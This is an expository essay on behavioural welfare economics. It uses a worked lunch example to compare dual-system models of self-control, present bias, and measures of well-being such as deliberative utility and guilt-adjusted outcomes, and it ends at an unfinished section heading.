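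He would also need to know how impulsive the person choosing was. In a second experiment, with 69 students and real snacks only, Shiv and Fedorikhin asked people how impulsive, careless and easily tempted they were. Among those who rated themselves as more impulsive, 84% took cake when they had seven digits to remember and 40% when they had two. Among the rest, the figures were 38% and 37%. Shiv and Fedorikhin suggest that prudent people have thought about the consequences of indulgence so often that these come to mind even when they are busy. Each of the four groups had only about 17 members, so the percentages are imprecise, but a single value of h for everyone would clearly fit these data badly.

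In a follow-up, Shiv and Fedorikhin asked students who had chosen under the heavier load whether they wanted to change their minds. About 90% of those who had picked cake said no, as did a similar share of those who had picked fruit. Yet students in the main experiment had rated the cake's consequences at about 3 out of 7 and the fruit's at about 6. Perhaps the students who kept the cake thought the pleasure was worth it. But they answered immediately after choosing, and may have felt regret later, as Ruth does at three o'clock.

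Other people can set h and M for Ruth. Shiv and Fedorikhin point out that shops could sell more tempting products by playing distracting music, and Loewenstein notes that high-pressure salespeople insist on an immediate decision, presumably because they know that cravings subside. If the canteen manager puts the cake by the till and keeps the radio loud, Ruth's lunch record partly reflects his interests, and an observer who reads it as a record of her preferences would mistake some of his interests for hers.

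### Variants of the model

Economists have described the conflict in several ways, and they disagree about who or what makes the decision. Shefrin (2025) traces the first formal economic model with two systems to a paper that he and Richard Thaler published in 1981. The model divides a person into a *planner*, who takes the long view, and a *doer*, whom the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) describes as myopic. (This planner is a part of the person, unlike the planner in machine learning.) The two have separate preferences, and the planner tries to control the doer. The model deals only with how much to spend and save.

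Fudenberg and Levine extend the idea to other choices. Their long-run self faces a new short-run self in each period. The long-run self moves first and can give up some utility to change what the short-run self wants. Then the short-run self acts. Both care equally about the present, but only the long-run self cares about the future. Fudenberg and Levine prove that this game has the same outcome as a single decision problem in which one person loses utility by exercising self-control. In the simplest version, the loss is proportional to the immediate pleasure she gives up. This is a narrower reading of the lunch formula, in which M(x) must be the immediate pleasure of x, and U(x) includes that pleasure and everything that follows.

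They apply the model to someone who divides her wealth between spending and saving in each period. With the utility function they use, if she gives next period's utility a weight of δ relative to this period's, and her cost of restraint is h, she saves a share δ/(1 + h(1 − δ)) of her wealth. With δ at 0.9, she would save 90% if h were 0 and about 82% if h were 1. Her saving falls gradually as h rises, and an observer could not tell from her steady behaviour whether she is tempted or just a little less patient.

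In another version, she visits a bank before going to a nightclub. There is nothing to consume at the bank, so she withdraws only what she wants to spend and needs no restraint later. If she unexpectedly wins a small sum in cash at the club, she spends all of it, but she would save most of it if it arrived in her account. Fudenberg and Levine use this to explain a puzzle about risk. Many people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105. The standard theory implies that someone with $340,000 who would refuse that bet at every level of wealth up to $350,000 should also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670. Hardly anyone would refuse the second bet. In their model, she judges the small bet against the cash in her pocket and refuses it if she is carrying $2,100 or less. She judges the large bet against her savings and accepts it, so her attitude to the small bet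 is a poor guide to what she wants for her savings.

Gul and Pesendorfer model choice without a second self. In their model, a person chooses between lunch menus in the morning, and her preferences do not change during the day. Their main assumption, *set betweenness*, is that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu combining the two is no better than A and no worse than B. Ruth satisfies it at h = 0.2. A menu with only salad is worth 10 to her, a menu with only cake is worth 3, and a menu with both is worth 8, because she takes the salad but resisting the cake takes away 2. The other three assumptions are that her ranking of menus is complete and transitive, that it has no sudden jumps, and that mixing two menus with the same third menu does not reverse their order. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's choices between menus satisfy all four assumptions exactly when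 a formula of this form describes those choices.

So far each unit of restraint has lowered a dish's V by the same amount. *Uphill self-control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2010) extends Gul and Pesendorfer's theory to cases where each further unit lowers V by more than the last. Suppose that restraint lowers V by 0.1 times the square of the gap. With all three dishes on the counter, V is 10 − 10 = 0 for the salad, 8 − 3.6 = 4.4 for the sandwich and 3 for the cake, so Ruth takes the sandwich. Without the cake, the salad's gap shrinks from 10 to 4 and its V is 10 − 1.6 = 8.4, while the sandwich's is 8, so she takes the salad. Removing a cake that she wouldn't have eaten has changed her choice between the other two dishes, which violates the Weak Axiom even though she is equally tired in both cases.

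Fudenberg and Levine also favour rising costs, partly because of the memory experiment. If holding seven digits in mind takes some of the same effort as resisting cake, then each unit of resistance has a higher cost for a person doing both. They derive a further prediction that can be tested without a brain scanner. Suppose diners choose between cake and fruit but know they may get no dessert. With a constant cost per unit, lowering the chance of dessert scales everything down equally and changes nobody's choice. With rising costs, it should lead more people to choose the fruit. Take Ruth's case with the squared cost and only salad and cake on offer. If she is sure to get what she orders, the cake is worth 3 and the salad 0, so she orders the cake. If the canteen fills only half its orders, the salad is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 and the cake 1.5, so she orders the salad.

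A smoothly rising h in the lunch formula may be the wrong way to model addiction. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) starts from the premises that addicts' drug use is frequently a mistake, that past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger it, and that they understand and manage this weakness. In its model, a person in a "cold" mode considers all the consequences of her options, but a cue can put her into a "hot" mode, in which she takes the drug whatever her preferences are. In the lunch formula, a cue would make h jump from zero to infinity, and Ruth would then never settle for a sandwich. She could still exercise control in the cold mode, for instance by walking to work along a street without a bakery.

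Fudenberg and Levine remark that observed choices may not distinguish someone who regrets a mistake from someone who regrets an act she would have avoided if self-control had been easier that day. An addict who relapses after meeting an old dealer could fit either description. So when Bernheim and Rangel call relapse a mistake, they are interpreting it, and they need the evidence they cite from psychology, neuroscience and clinical practice to support that interpretation.

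A more recent model also puts one system in charge at a time, but makes the fast system erratic where Bernheim and Rangel make it compulsive. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, assume that with probability α a slow "System 2" takes the option with the highest utility. Otherwise a fast "System 1" picks at random, with chances proportional to weights w that may reflect how familiar or eye-catching each option is. For an option that is not the best, the probability of choice is

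P(x) = (1 − α) w(x) / Σ w(y),

and for the best option it is higher by α. The rule for System 1, known as the Luce rule, is the same as the exponential rule for noisy choice if w(x) stands for exp(u(x)/noise). Say that α is 0.6 and that the weights are 1 for the salad, 2 for the sandwich and 7 for the cake. Ruth then takes the salad 64% of the time, the sandwich 8% and the cake 28%.

The two kinds of model make different predictions about the sandwich. If tiredness raises h, then on moderately tired days Ruth should take the sandwich every time. If tiredness lowers α, the sandwich's share rises slowly but never passes 20%, as she switches from the salad to the cake. A canteen could check this in its sales records if it knew how tired its customers were. Masatlioglu and Vu report that their model fits data from an experiment on earlier and later rewards better than several standard statistical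 models, such as logit and probit. None of those models includes a cost of restraint, so the comparison doesn't show which way of combining the systems is correct.

### Objections to the two systems

The systems may not be separate. Fudenberg and Levine cite brain scans which suggest that impulsive behaviour and long-term planning involve different areas of the brain, though they admit that their own model fits the brain's structure only crudely. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Neuroeconomics*, note that scans show only associations, not which area caused a choice. They also argue that behaviour requires a "fluid interaction" between thought and emotion. When injury or stress disturbs the emotional systems, a person cannot regulate her behaviour properly even if her capacity for deliberation is intact. On this view, an observer could not discover Ruth's deliberative preferences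 by imagining her without emotions, because she would not deliberate well without them.

Guilt, for example, is hard to assign to M or U. It is an emotion that Ruth feels at the counter, so it seems to belong in M, where it would strengthen the push towards the salad. But on Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's account, people acquire guilt to serve their long-run interests, which is a reason to include it in U. Either placement could predict the same lunches, but an observer who took U to be what is good for Ruth would draw different conclusions about her welfare depending on where he put guilt.

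The formula doesn't require two systems. Gul and Pesendorfer derive it for one person with stable preferences, and Fudenberg and Levine accept that their model could describe a single self. Masatlioglu and Vu also interpret α in their model as the chance that someone remembers which option was best, or that she trusts a recommended ranking. A good fit to people's choices is therefore weak evidence that the mind has two parts. Evidence against the two parts would not refute the formula, but it would remove a reason for giving U special authority. If U is only one term in an equation that predicts Ruth's lunch choices, the observer needs another argument for treating it as her considered view.

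Another objection concerns the claim that h rises with fatigue. Large replications found that exerting self-control on one task has little or no effect on self-control in the next. Psychologists long thought it left less for the next task, because they saw willpower as a limited store, and Fudenberg and Levine appeal to this idea in arguing for rising costs. Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested the effect in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants, and Vohs and colleagues (2021) tested it in 36 laboratories with about 3,500. In both studies, the average effect was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant.

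These replications tested what happens when one demanding task follows another. Shiv and Fedorikhin's students were still holding the digits in mind when they chose, so the failure to find depletion doesn't contradict their result. We also can't learn much from brief laboratory tasks about the effects of a sleepless night or a week of severe stress. But the replications do undermine the assumption that Ruth's morning of hard work must have used up her self-control by noon. An observer who wants to say that her h was high needs evidence about the conditions at the counter, beyond the time of day.

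The model still predicts that if some condition changes how heavily the affective push counts, and leaves U and M alone, Ruth's choices will shift in the order given by U + hM. The formula does not specify which conditions do this, and it also allows other explanations of the same lunch. Suppose h was 0.2 all along. Ruth would still have taken the cake if the smell of fresh baking had raised M(cake) from 10 to more than 35, or if the bad morning had raised U(cake) from 3 to more than 8. In the second case, her choice would have conflicted much less with her deliberative judgment.

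## Deliberative utility as the measure of well-being

If Ruth's two systems rank her lunch options differently, an observer could use one of the rankings to judge her well-being, and the deliberative one is the obvious candidate. On this proposal, she is better off the higher the deliberative utility U of what she eats. With the numbers used so far, the salad is worth 10 to her, the sandwich 8 and the cake 3, so on a tired day when she takes the cake, she is 7 units worse off than if she had eaten the salad. Her craving and the effort of restraint explain why she took the cake, but they don't count towards how well off she is.

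U covers how Ruth feels at lunch and at three o'clock, and what a daily slice of cake does to her health. A measure based on craving would leave out the later effects, because a craving responds mainly to what is on the counter. U also matches the plan she makes when rested and her regret afterwards, and it explains why someone who expects to give in at noon might pay a canteen to refuse to serve her cake.

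### Long-run preferences

Economists most often apply the idea to *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the standard formula, a person at time t chooses whatever maximises

u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + …],

where u(t) is her utility at time t. The factor δ, usually just below 1, represents ordinary impatience and shrinks each period by the same proportion relative to the one before it. The factor β, between 0 and 1, shrinks everything except the present. The *long-run criterion* measures her well-being by the same sum with β set to 1. It leaves δ alone, because constant discounting never makes a person abandon a plan merely because its date has arrived.

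The investor in the example from Beshears and colleagues had a β of ½ and a δ of 1. We can give Ruth the same values, treat lunch as one period and the afternoon as the next, and split each dish's U into the pleasure it gives at lunch and its effects afterwards.

| Dish | Pleasure at lunch | Effects afterwards | Long-run value | Value seen from breakfast | Value seen from noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
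| salad | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| sandwich | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| cake | 10 | −7 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

When Ruth chooses at breakfast, both lunch and the afternoon are in the future, so β halves the weight on both and she ranks the dishes in the same order as the long-run criterion. At noon, β halves only the weight on the afternoon, and she ranks the cake first.

This is a special case of the lunch formula. If M is the pleasure at lunch, the value of a dish at noon is β(U + hM), where h = (1 − β)/β. When β is ½, h is 1 and Ruth takes the cake. So for a person whose only temptation is immediate pleasure, the long-run criterion is deliberative utility.

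The criterion doesn't treat choices made at breakfast as automatically correct. Suppose Ruth can pay at breakfast to have the canteen refuse her the cake and serve the salad. If the fee is due at lunch, she will accept any fee below 7 units, the salad's long-run advantage over the cake. If she has to pay immediately, β halves the benefit but not the fee, and she will accept at most 3.5. By the long-run criterion, she undervalues the arrangement even when she is calm.

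One reason to count β as a bias, even though Ruth really does care more about the present at noon, is that even then she would reject this extra weight as a rule. Suppose she has to choose one dish for both today and tomorrow. At lunch today, she would value the salad at 5 + 5 = 10 and the cake at 6.5 + 1.5 = 8, so she would choose the salad. She would most like cake today and salad tomorrow, but tomorrow she will want to postpone the salad again. The long-run ranking therefore has some support from Ruth when she is tempted as well as when she is calm. This argument assumes that the formula describes her correctly, and it would fail if today's bad morning had made the cake unusually good for her.

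Her regret is weaker support than it seems. By three o'clock the pleasure of the cake is over and only its harm of 7 remains, whereas the salad would still be doing her good. If the cake had given her 20 units of pleasure instead of 10, its long-run value would have been 13 and it would have been the right lunch. She might still regret it at three if she compared only what was left. Her regret counts against the cake only if she also takes into account the pleasure she has already had.

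Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, recommends relying on people's long-run choices rather than choices that reflect present bias, provided the long-run choices rest on a realistic view of the facts. He presents this as an application of a broader presumption in favour of informed choice. He does not equate well-being with whatever the deliberative system ranks highest.

### What the craving adds

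A measure that ignores the affective system could rate a joyless life highly. Ruth could eat salad every day of her working life, enjoy none of it and still get the highest score every time. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue compare much consumption to an interrogation in which people torture themselves, and U leaves out this discomfort of self-control. People also regret restraint, which is the subject of the paper *Repenting Hyperopia*.

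A defender can reply that U need not leave out pleasure. In the table, the cake's U of 3 already includes 10 units of enjoyment, and without them it would be −7. The long-run criterion counts the pleasure at lunch in full, but only once. But this reply works only if the deliberative system gives enjoyment its proper weight. Someone raised to think of pleasure as frivolous might deliberate calmly and give the cake a U of −7. Her U would then be a poor measure of her well-being, and nothing in the two-system model would reveal the error.

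Ruth can also learn from her feelings something that her plan left out. A sudden distaste for the salad may be the first sign that it has gone off. Pham, in *Emotion and Rationality*, distinguishes feelings that the option itself arouses from those with an unrelated source. People often use the first kind to judge an option's value. Such judgements are quick and fairly consistent, but they are short-sighted and respond too little to quantity. Feelings from an unrelated source can mislead people about the option. In one experiment that Pham reviews, people who tasted a soft drink after a pleasant film rated it more highly than people who tasted it after an unpleasant one.

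This distinction suggests a better rule for Ruth's observer than ignoring M altogether. If the smell of the cake attracts her, her craving is some evidence that she will enjoy it. If she wants it because her manager shouted at her, the craving may be no evidence about the cake at all, though she might still find it comforting. Pham concludes that it would be misleading to call emotion rational or irrational in general, and the evidence on moods illustrates why. Intense anxiety leads people to choose before they have considered every option. Mild sadness tends to make people reason more carefully, and one study found that it made their preferences more transitive, while a good mood made them less so. An observer who wanted Ruth's most consistent ranking might therefore do better to ask her when she is mildly sad than when she is in a good mood.

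Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2007), in *The Heat of the Moment*, treat impulsive behaviour as affect overriding deliberation, but they too deny that emotions are a wholly negative influence. So one can use their model to predict Ruth's lunch without accepting U as the measure of her good.

### When thinking makes the choice worse

Deliberation can also cause mistakes. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) asked 43 women at the University of Virginia to evaluate five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, one showed a cartoon of animals in a balloon, and two showed photographs of cats with humorous captions. Before rating the posters, about half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. The experimenter then told each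 student that she could take one poster home, and left the room while she chose.

Of the students who had not analysed their reasons, 20 of 21 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. An experimenter who did not know which group each student had been in telephoned them an average of 25 days later and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a combined scale, the students who had analysed their reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied.

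Before choosing, the students who gave reasons rated the poster they went on to take as highly as the other students rated theirs. Wilson and colleagues suggest that some features of a picture are easier to put into words than others, and that these are not always the features that make people like it. Someone may struggle to say why a painting of water lilies appeals to her but easily explain what is funny about a cat on a rope. The reasons she gives then shift her judgement for a while, but her usual way of looking at pictures returns once the poster is on her wall.

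The experiment doesn't show that the students were unhappy because they had chosen the wrong poster. Those who analysed their reasons and still chose a painting were also less satisfied than the other students who chose paintings, and only one student in the comparison group chose a humorous poster. The sample was small and the stakes were low. But the experiment improves on earlier work in that the students themselves became less satisfied. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that students who analysed their reasons for liking different strawberry jams agreed less with expert ratings than students who didn't, which isn't bad for someone who likes the jam she picks.

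The natural defence is that writing down reasons for five minutes is a poor way to deliberate. An earlier study of political attitudes gives this some support, because people who knew little about politics changed their views after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. Wilson and colleagues looked for a similar difference between people who knew more and less about art. However, this defence replaces the U a person actually has with the U she would have if she deliberated well, so anyone who makes it has to say what deliberating well involves.

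Even careful deliberation depends on forecasts. At breakfast Ruth has to predict how she will feel at noon, and she may have little idea how much comfort the cake would bring after a bad morning. Suppose she expects 10 units of pleasure from the cake but would get 18. Its true long-run value is then 11, one more than the salad's, so her plan to eat the salad is a mistake and her craving for cake leads her to the better lunch. Sunstein distinguishes whether people know what they like while they are having it from whether they know beforehand what they will like. Even people who clearly know the first may not know the second.

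People can also forecast wrongly when they are tempted, so mistaken forecasts are not a general reason to trust the tempted chooser. The addicts who valued a dose of buprenorphine more highly when deprived may have been overestimating their future cravings, and a hungry person may expect the cake to be better than it is. The sensible correction is to improve the forecast, for instance by asking Ruth to record how she felt after each lunch and use the record when planning the next week's lunches. If she still plans the salad, her plan is better evidence than before. The corrected measure may differ a good deal from her original U.

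### A rational agent inside the person

The objections so far have assumed that Ruth has a deliberative ranking, even if it contains errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden question whether people have such a ranking. In their view, *preference purification*, the reconstruction of "true" preferences from inconsistent choices, presupposes an *inner rational agent*. This agent would be a part of the person with complete and consistent preferences, and ordinary psychology would distort its instructions. Economists who purify preferences use psychology to explain the distortions but give no psychological account of the agent.

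Ruth's deliberative system looks like such an agent, since it ranks every dish and would act on the ranking if h were zero. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reject this defence. In psychologists' two-system theories, the fast, automatic system evolved first, and the slow, reflective system evolved later and helps when the fast one runs into difficulty. The reflective system therefore need not be able to make all of a person's decisions by itself, or have a settled preference about cake. They accept that two-system models may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit, but are more doubtful about applying them to everyday inconsistencies.

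When people choose inconsistently, often neither choice was made in a calmer state, so an observer can't use calmness to decide which to trust. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had just been given the same mug, and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. The two groups faced the same possible outcomes, and neither was hungry or in a hurry. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but an observer can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

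Their main argument is a thought experiment. Joe, an ordinary customer, takes whichever of cream cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe without limits on his attention, information, intelligence or self-control, the limits Thaler and Sunstein blame for bad decisions. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. To rank them he still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and logic doesn't determine how much weight each should get. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he can take whichever is more prominent, as Joe does, without breaking any principle of reasoning. A perfect reasoner's choices could therefore depend on the display.

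Requiring a fully rational person to rank every pair of options would not let an observer discover what Joe prefers. SuperReasoner would then have to fill the gaps in his ranking, arbitrarily if necessary, but Joe has never filled them.

In Ruth's case, the argument casts doubt on the table's numbers, which give a unit of pleasure at lunch the same weight as a unit of benefit afterwards. Suppose that on reflection she would accept any weight on pleasure from 1 to 1.6. The salad is then worth 10, the sandwich between 8 and 10.4, and the cake between 3 and 9. There is therefore no fact about whether her deliberative system prefers the salad or the sandwich. Yet the cake is worth less than either of them at every weight in the range, so missing preferences can prevent some judgements about her well-being but not others.

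### Informed preferences and a working presumption

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that an observer can look for better preferences without supposing that people have an inner rational agent. He distinguishes a person's *actual* preferences from her *informed* preferences, which she can form from accurate information and considered judgement, and from the *ideal* preferences she would have with complete information and unlimited ability. He defends informed preferences. A critic of ideal preferences can say that if Ruth knew everything, she would be so different that her wishes would have little to do with what is good for the actual Ruth. Her informed preferences can rest on incomplete information and be partly inconsistent, and still be recognisably hers.

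Fumagalli answers the inner-agent objection by arguing that the tests for an informed preference concern the preference itself, not the mental process that produced it. An observer can check whether she knew what was in the dish, and whether her ranking avoids cycles, even if he doesn't know which mental system produced the ranking. Fumagalli also cites experiments in which people were willing to revise cyclical choices once they noticed the cycle, so consistency is not just a standard imposed by economists. Where the evidence doesn't settle a preference, the observer can report a range. For the mug, he could treat the two median valuations as rough bounds and conclude that a price of $2 is good for a typical buyer and a price of $10 is not.

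This reply is a convincing defence of informed preference, but it supports deliberative utility less well. If Ruth's plan counts because she was informed and consistent when she made it, then it doesn't matter that the plan came from her deliberative system. A craving that passed the same tests would also count. Fumagalli's own position also needs more support than he gives it. He holds that being well off consists in satisfying informed preferences, partly on the grounds that people with informed and consistent preferences tend to do better. But that tendency would make informed preferences good evidence of well-being even if well-being were something else, such as health or enjoyment.

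Sunstein proposes that outsiders should presume that each person is the best judge of what will promote her own well-being, to the extent that she is adequately informed and sufficiently free of biases. This way, he doesn't have to settle what well-being is. To apply the presumption, he would ask what people choose when they are informed, when they choose actively instead of accepting a default, when they are free of biases such as present bias and unrealistic optimism, and when they attend to everything that matters.

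In Laibson's figures for retirement plans, about 70% of employees take part when the firm asks everyone to choose. This is some evidence that enrolling serves most employees, including many who would never have signed up unprompted. It is also a reason to doubt that it suits all of the 90% who take part when enrolment is the default. The first two questions don't show which dish is better for Ruth, because she knows both and chose actively at breakfast and at noon. The question about present bias favours the salad.

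The presumption is rebuttable. If someone's informed choices led to a life that was painful, brutal and short, Sunstein would not accept that it was good for her merely because she had chosen it. He thinks such cases are rare, since many different lives can be good. He hopes that people with different theories of well-being can all accept the presumption for practical purposes. The drawback of this wide appeal is that much depends on what counts as "sufficiently free" of bias. In the case of the mugs, an observer would still have to decide which valuation is the biased one.

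Regulators often hope to avoid that decision by correcting only a person's choice of means and leaving her ends alone. This is easy when someone wants an apple but picks a closed box that contains a pear. But Sunstein observes that she probably wants the apple for its taste or for her health, and could be wrong about either. At the most general level, everything she chooses is a means to a good life, so a promise to respect only that end would barely limit what a regulator could correct.

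### Subtracting the bias

Some economists have tried to separate ends from errors by calculation. They start with a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised. In the first, a person can have $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, she can have an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain sum in the first choice and the chance of the larger prize in the second.

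*Expected utility theory*, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out this pair of choices. It requires a person to rank gambles by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, her first choice implies that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000), and her second implies the reverse.

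*Cumulative prospect theory* can describe both choices. It replaces probabilities with decision weights, so that the step from 99% to certainty can matter more than the step from 10% to 11%. It also treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and multiplies losses by a factor λ, usually greater than 1. In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed using the theory to correct people's choices, for example when a doctor has to decide for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. The doctor estimates the patient's utilities, decision weights and λ, discards the weights and λ as distortions, and ranks the treatments by expected utility.

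Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that nobody has identified an error of reasoning here. People who face Allais's choices have just heard the probabilities and have no false beliefs about them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would accept the calculation as a way of tidying inconsistent answers so that the doctor can use them, as long as she doesn't claim to have found what the patient really preferred.

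In *Merely Means Paternalist?*, Thoma (2023) argues that the correction fails even if expected utility theory is the right standard and prospect theory describes people accurately. She first doubts that the estimated utilities capture everything a person cares about. Two people may make identical choices between gambles even though one cares only about the money and the other also values the chance of losing nothing. Discarding λ may correct a mistake by the first person, but it discards one of the second person's ends. An observer needs evidence beyond their choices to tell them apart.

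In her other argument, Thoma grants that the utilities are correct. She imagines a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally, however many he has eaten, but prefers 47 cookies for certain to an even chance of 100 or none because he dislikes taking chances. His cousin also values every cookie equally but prefers the gamble. Neither seems irrational, and both can satisfy expected utility theory, which can represent the Cookie Monster's caution with a utility function that rises more slowly with each additional cookie. That function doesn't measure how much he values each cookie, but the theory doesn't require it to. Someone who chose the gamble for him would respect his goal but override a reasonable way of pursuing it.

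The proposed correction removes loss aversion from everyone's preferences. Suppose a person values each dollar equally, weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and does not distort probabilities. An even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 scores 75 − 100 = −25, so she refuses it. After the correction it scores 75 − 50 = +25, and her adviser accepts it for her, on the assumption that all of her caution was a mistake. Thoma would instead look for the expected utility model that comes closest to her actual choices, which would keep as much of her caution as the theory allows.

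An observer who works out Ruth's U by subtracting hM from her choices makes a similar assumption. Suppose h is 1, so the cake scores 3 + 10 = 13 when she chooses. If half of the push towards it is comfort she would defend on reflection, the correct split is 8 + 5. The total is still 13, so she chooses the same lunches, but the cake is worth as much to her as the sandwich.

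## The objective function as the measure of well-being

Deliberative utility assigns Ruth 8 units for a sandwich whether she eats it in an empty canteen or while looking at the cake. If resisting the cake is unpleasant, this measure omits part of her experience. An observer could include it by judging her well-being by the objective function V, which subtracts the disutility of restraint from deliberative utility. By this measure, she does best when her lunch serves her goals and she can eat it without fighting a craving.

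### Three verdicts on the same lunch

Ruth maximises V, so V ranks the dishes on any one menu exactly as her choices do. She takes the sandwich when h is 0.8 and the cake when it is 1.5, and an observer who uses V has to conclude that she chose the best available lunch both times, despite her regret at three o'clock. As long as the menu stays the same, he cannot detect her mistakes, and neither can someone who relies on revealed preference.

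The two measures can disagree when the menu changes, because the effort restraint takes depends on dishes that Ruth doesn't eat. In each row of the table, she starts with all three dishes on the counter and is free to choose any of them.

| Change | Lunch before and after | Revealed preference | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.8, she resists everything else and eats the salad | sandwich, salad | worse | 8 to 10, better | 3.2 to 2, worse |
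| h = 0.8, the canteen removes the cake | sandwich, sandwich | no difference | 8 to 8, no difference | 3.2 to 8, better |
| h = 0.8, the canteen offers only salad | sandwich, salad | worse | 8 to 10, better | 3.2 to 10, better |
| h = 1.5, the canteen removes the cake | cake, sandwich | worse | 3 to 8, better | 3 to 8, better |

In the first row, the salad is 2 units better for Ruth's goals than the sandwich but takes 3.2 more units of restraint. An observer who uses U would still urge her to eat the salad.

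Only V shows any benefit in the second row. This matters for judging a manager who puts the cake next to the till. He harms only the customers who give in if we measure well-being by U, but if we measure it by V, he also harms those who walk past the cake and wish they hadn't had to.

In the fourth row, revealed preference counts the loss of the cake against the change because she would have chosen it. She gains 5 units on both U and V. The two measures also move in the same direction in the third row, but the result there is odd because V reaches 10, its maximum for her, when the canteen sells only the dish she doesn't crave at all.

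V also makes giving in look surprisingly harmless. If a bad morning raises h from 0.8 to 1.5, Ruth switches from the sandwich to the cake and U falls from 8 to 3, but V falls only from 3.2 to 3. Even on the easier day, V was only 0.2 higher for the sandwich than for the cake, because restraint took away 4.8 of the sandwich's 8 units. Whether to believe this depends on whether those 4.8 units are a real loss to her.

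### Guilt as a cost

Loewenstein and O'Donoghue argue in their 2006 essay that the emotional costs of self-control are real and that policy should take them into account. They criticise behavioural law and economics for usually judging a policy by its final outcomes alone. By that standard, a policy that got more people to eat salad would count as a success however miserable they were while eating it. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue write that if law is meant to improve people's lives, guilt and fear "warrant treatment like costs of any type".

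Loewenstein and O'Donoghue define a vice as an activity whose long-term harm outweighs its short-term rewards. A person can resist some vices if she expects to feel guilty enough, but will give in to others regardless. Ideally, she would attach guilt only to the vices she can resist. The prospect of guilt would then always stop her, so she would never feel it. But people often can't tell in advance which activities are vices or which ones they can resist, so they attach guilt to the wrong activities. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue divide the results into four regions.

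| Region | Activity | Does she attach guilt to it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | not a vice | yes | guilt for no reason |
| b | a vice she can't resist | yes | the harm and the guilt |
| c | a vice she can resist | yes | she resists and feels no guilt |
| d | a vice she could have resisted | no | the harm without the guilt |

Someone who looks only at outcomes will want to enlarge region c at the expense of region d. Someone who also counts emotions has a reason to shrink regions a and b, even if nobody's behaviour improves. That is a reason to create *guilt-free zones*, arrangements that let people enjoy some things without guilt. For example, some diets allow unlimited amounts of certain foods, which makes it easier to eat them without guilt. But a guilt-free zone may also remove the guilt that was keeping someone away from a vice in region c.

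Suppose Ruth eats 20 lunches in a month and each episode of guilt lowers her well-being by 2 units. She feels guilty about a harmless lunch on eight days and about eating the cake on six. On another four days, the prospect of guilt makes her take the sandwich instead of the cake. Without the guilt, she would avoid 28 units of bad feeling but lose 20 units of deliberative utility by eating cake on those four days. She would be 8 units better off, although someone who looked only at her lunches would see a loss of 20. If guilt had kept her from the cake on six days instead of four, she would lose 30 units without it, so she would be slightly better off keeping the guilt.

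Loewenstein and O'Donoghue cite a study in which the psychologist Janet Polivy put women who wanted to lose weight on an "undiet" and told them to eat whatever they liked. Their weight didn't change, but they became less depressed and less dissatisfied with themselves. If weight is a fair measure of the harm, guilt about food had done these women little good. The essay doesn't estimate the size of the regions for anyone else, and they presumably vary a lot between people and between vices.

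The argument supports counting emotions that people actually feel, which is different from judging well-being by V. When h was 0.9, the prospect of guilt moved Ruth from the cake to the sandwich, which raised U from 3 to 8 but lowered V from 3 to 2.6. Judged by V, she would have been better off eating the cake without guilt. Guilt lowers V for some dishes and raises it for none, so removing guilt can never lower the highest V on a menu. An observer who used V would therefore see no drawback to guilt-free zones. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue do see one, because they measure well-being by people's outcomes minus the bad feelings they have along the way.

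Counting these feelings changes which policies look intrusive. Frightening people about smoking helps those who quit but makes life worse for those who don't. Food labels help people choose, but they can spoil a meal that someone was going to eat anyway. Restrictions on how firms sell may instead spare people the struggle of resisting temptation. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue give the example of shopping malls that pump out the smell of cookies. They also ask which parent is more heavy-handed, one who gets rid of the television or one who buys a huge one and threatens the children with dire consequences for watching it. They accept that supply restrictions can infringe on autonomy, interfere with legitimate consumption and encourage illegal sellers.

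Removing a bad feeling doesn't always make people better off. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue apply this reasoning to the "pain of paying", the discomfort of handing over money, which keeps people from spending too much. Credit cards reduce this pain at the till, but people then buy more and still have to pay the bill. In a survey of 88 adults, people expected to be more pleased by an unexpected $300 rebate on their credit card bills than by one on parking tickets, which suggests that card debt is especially painful to pay off. An observer who measured shoppers' feelings only in the shop would miss this later pain.

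### Is the cost felt?

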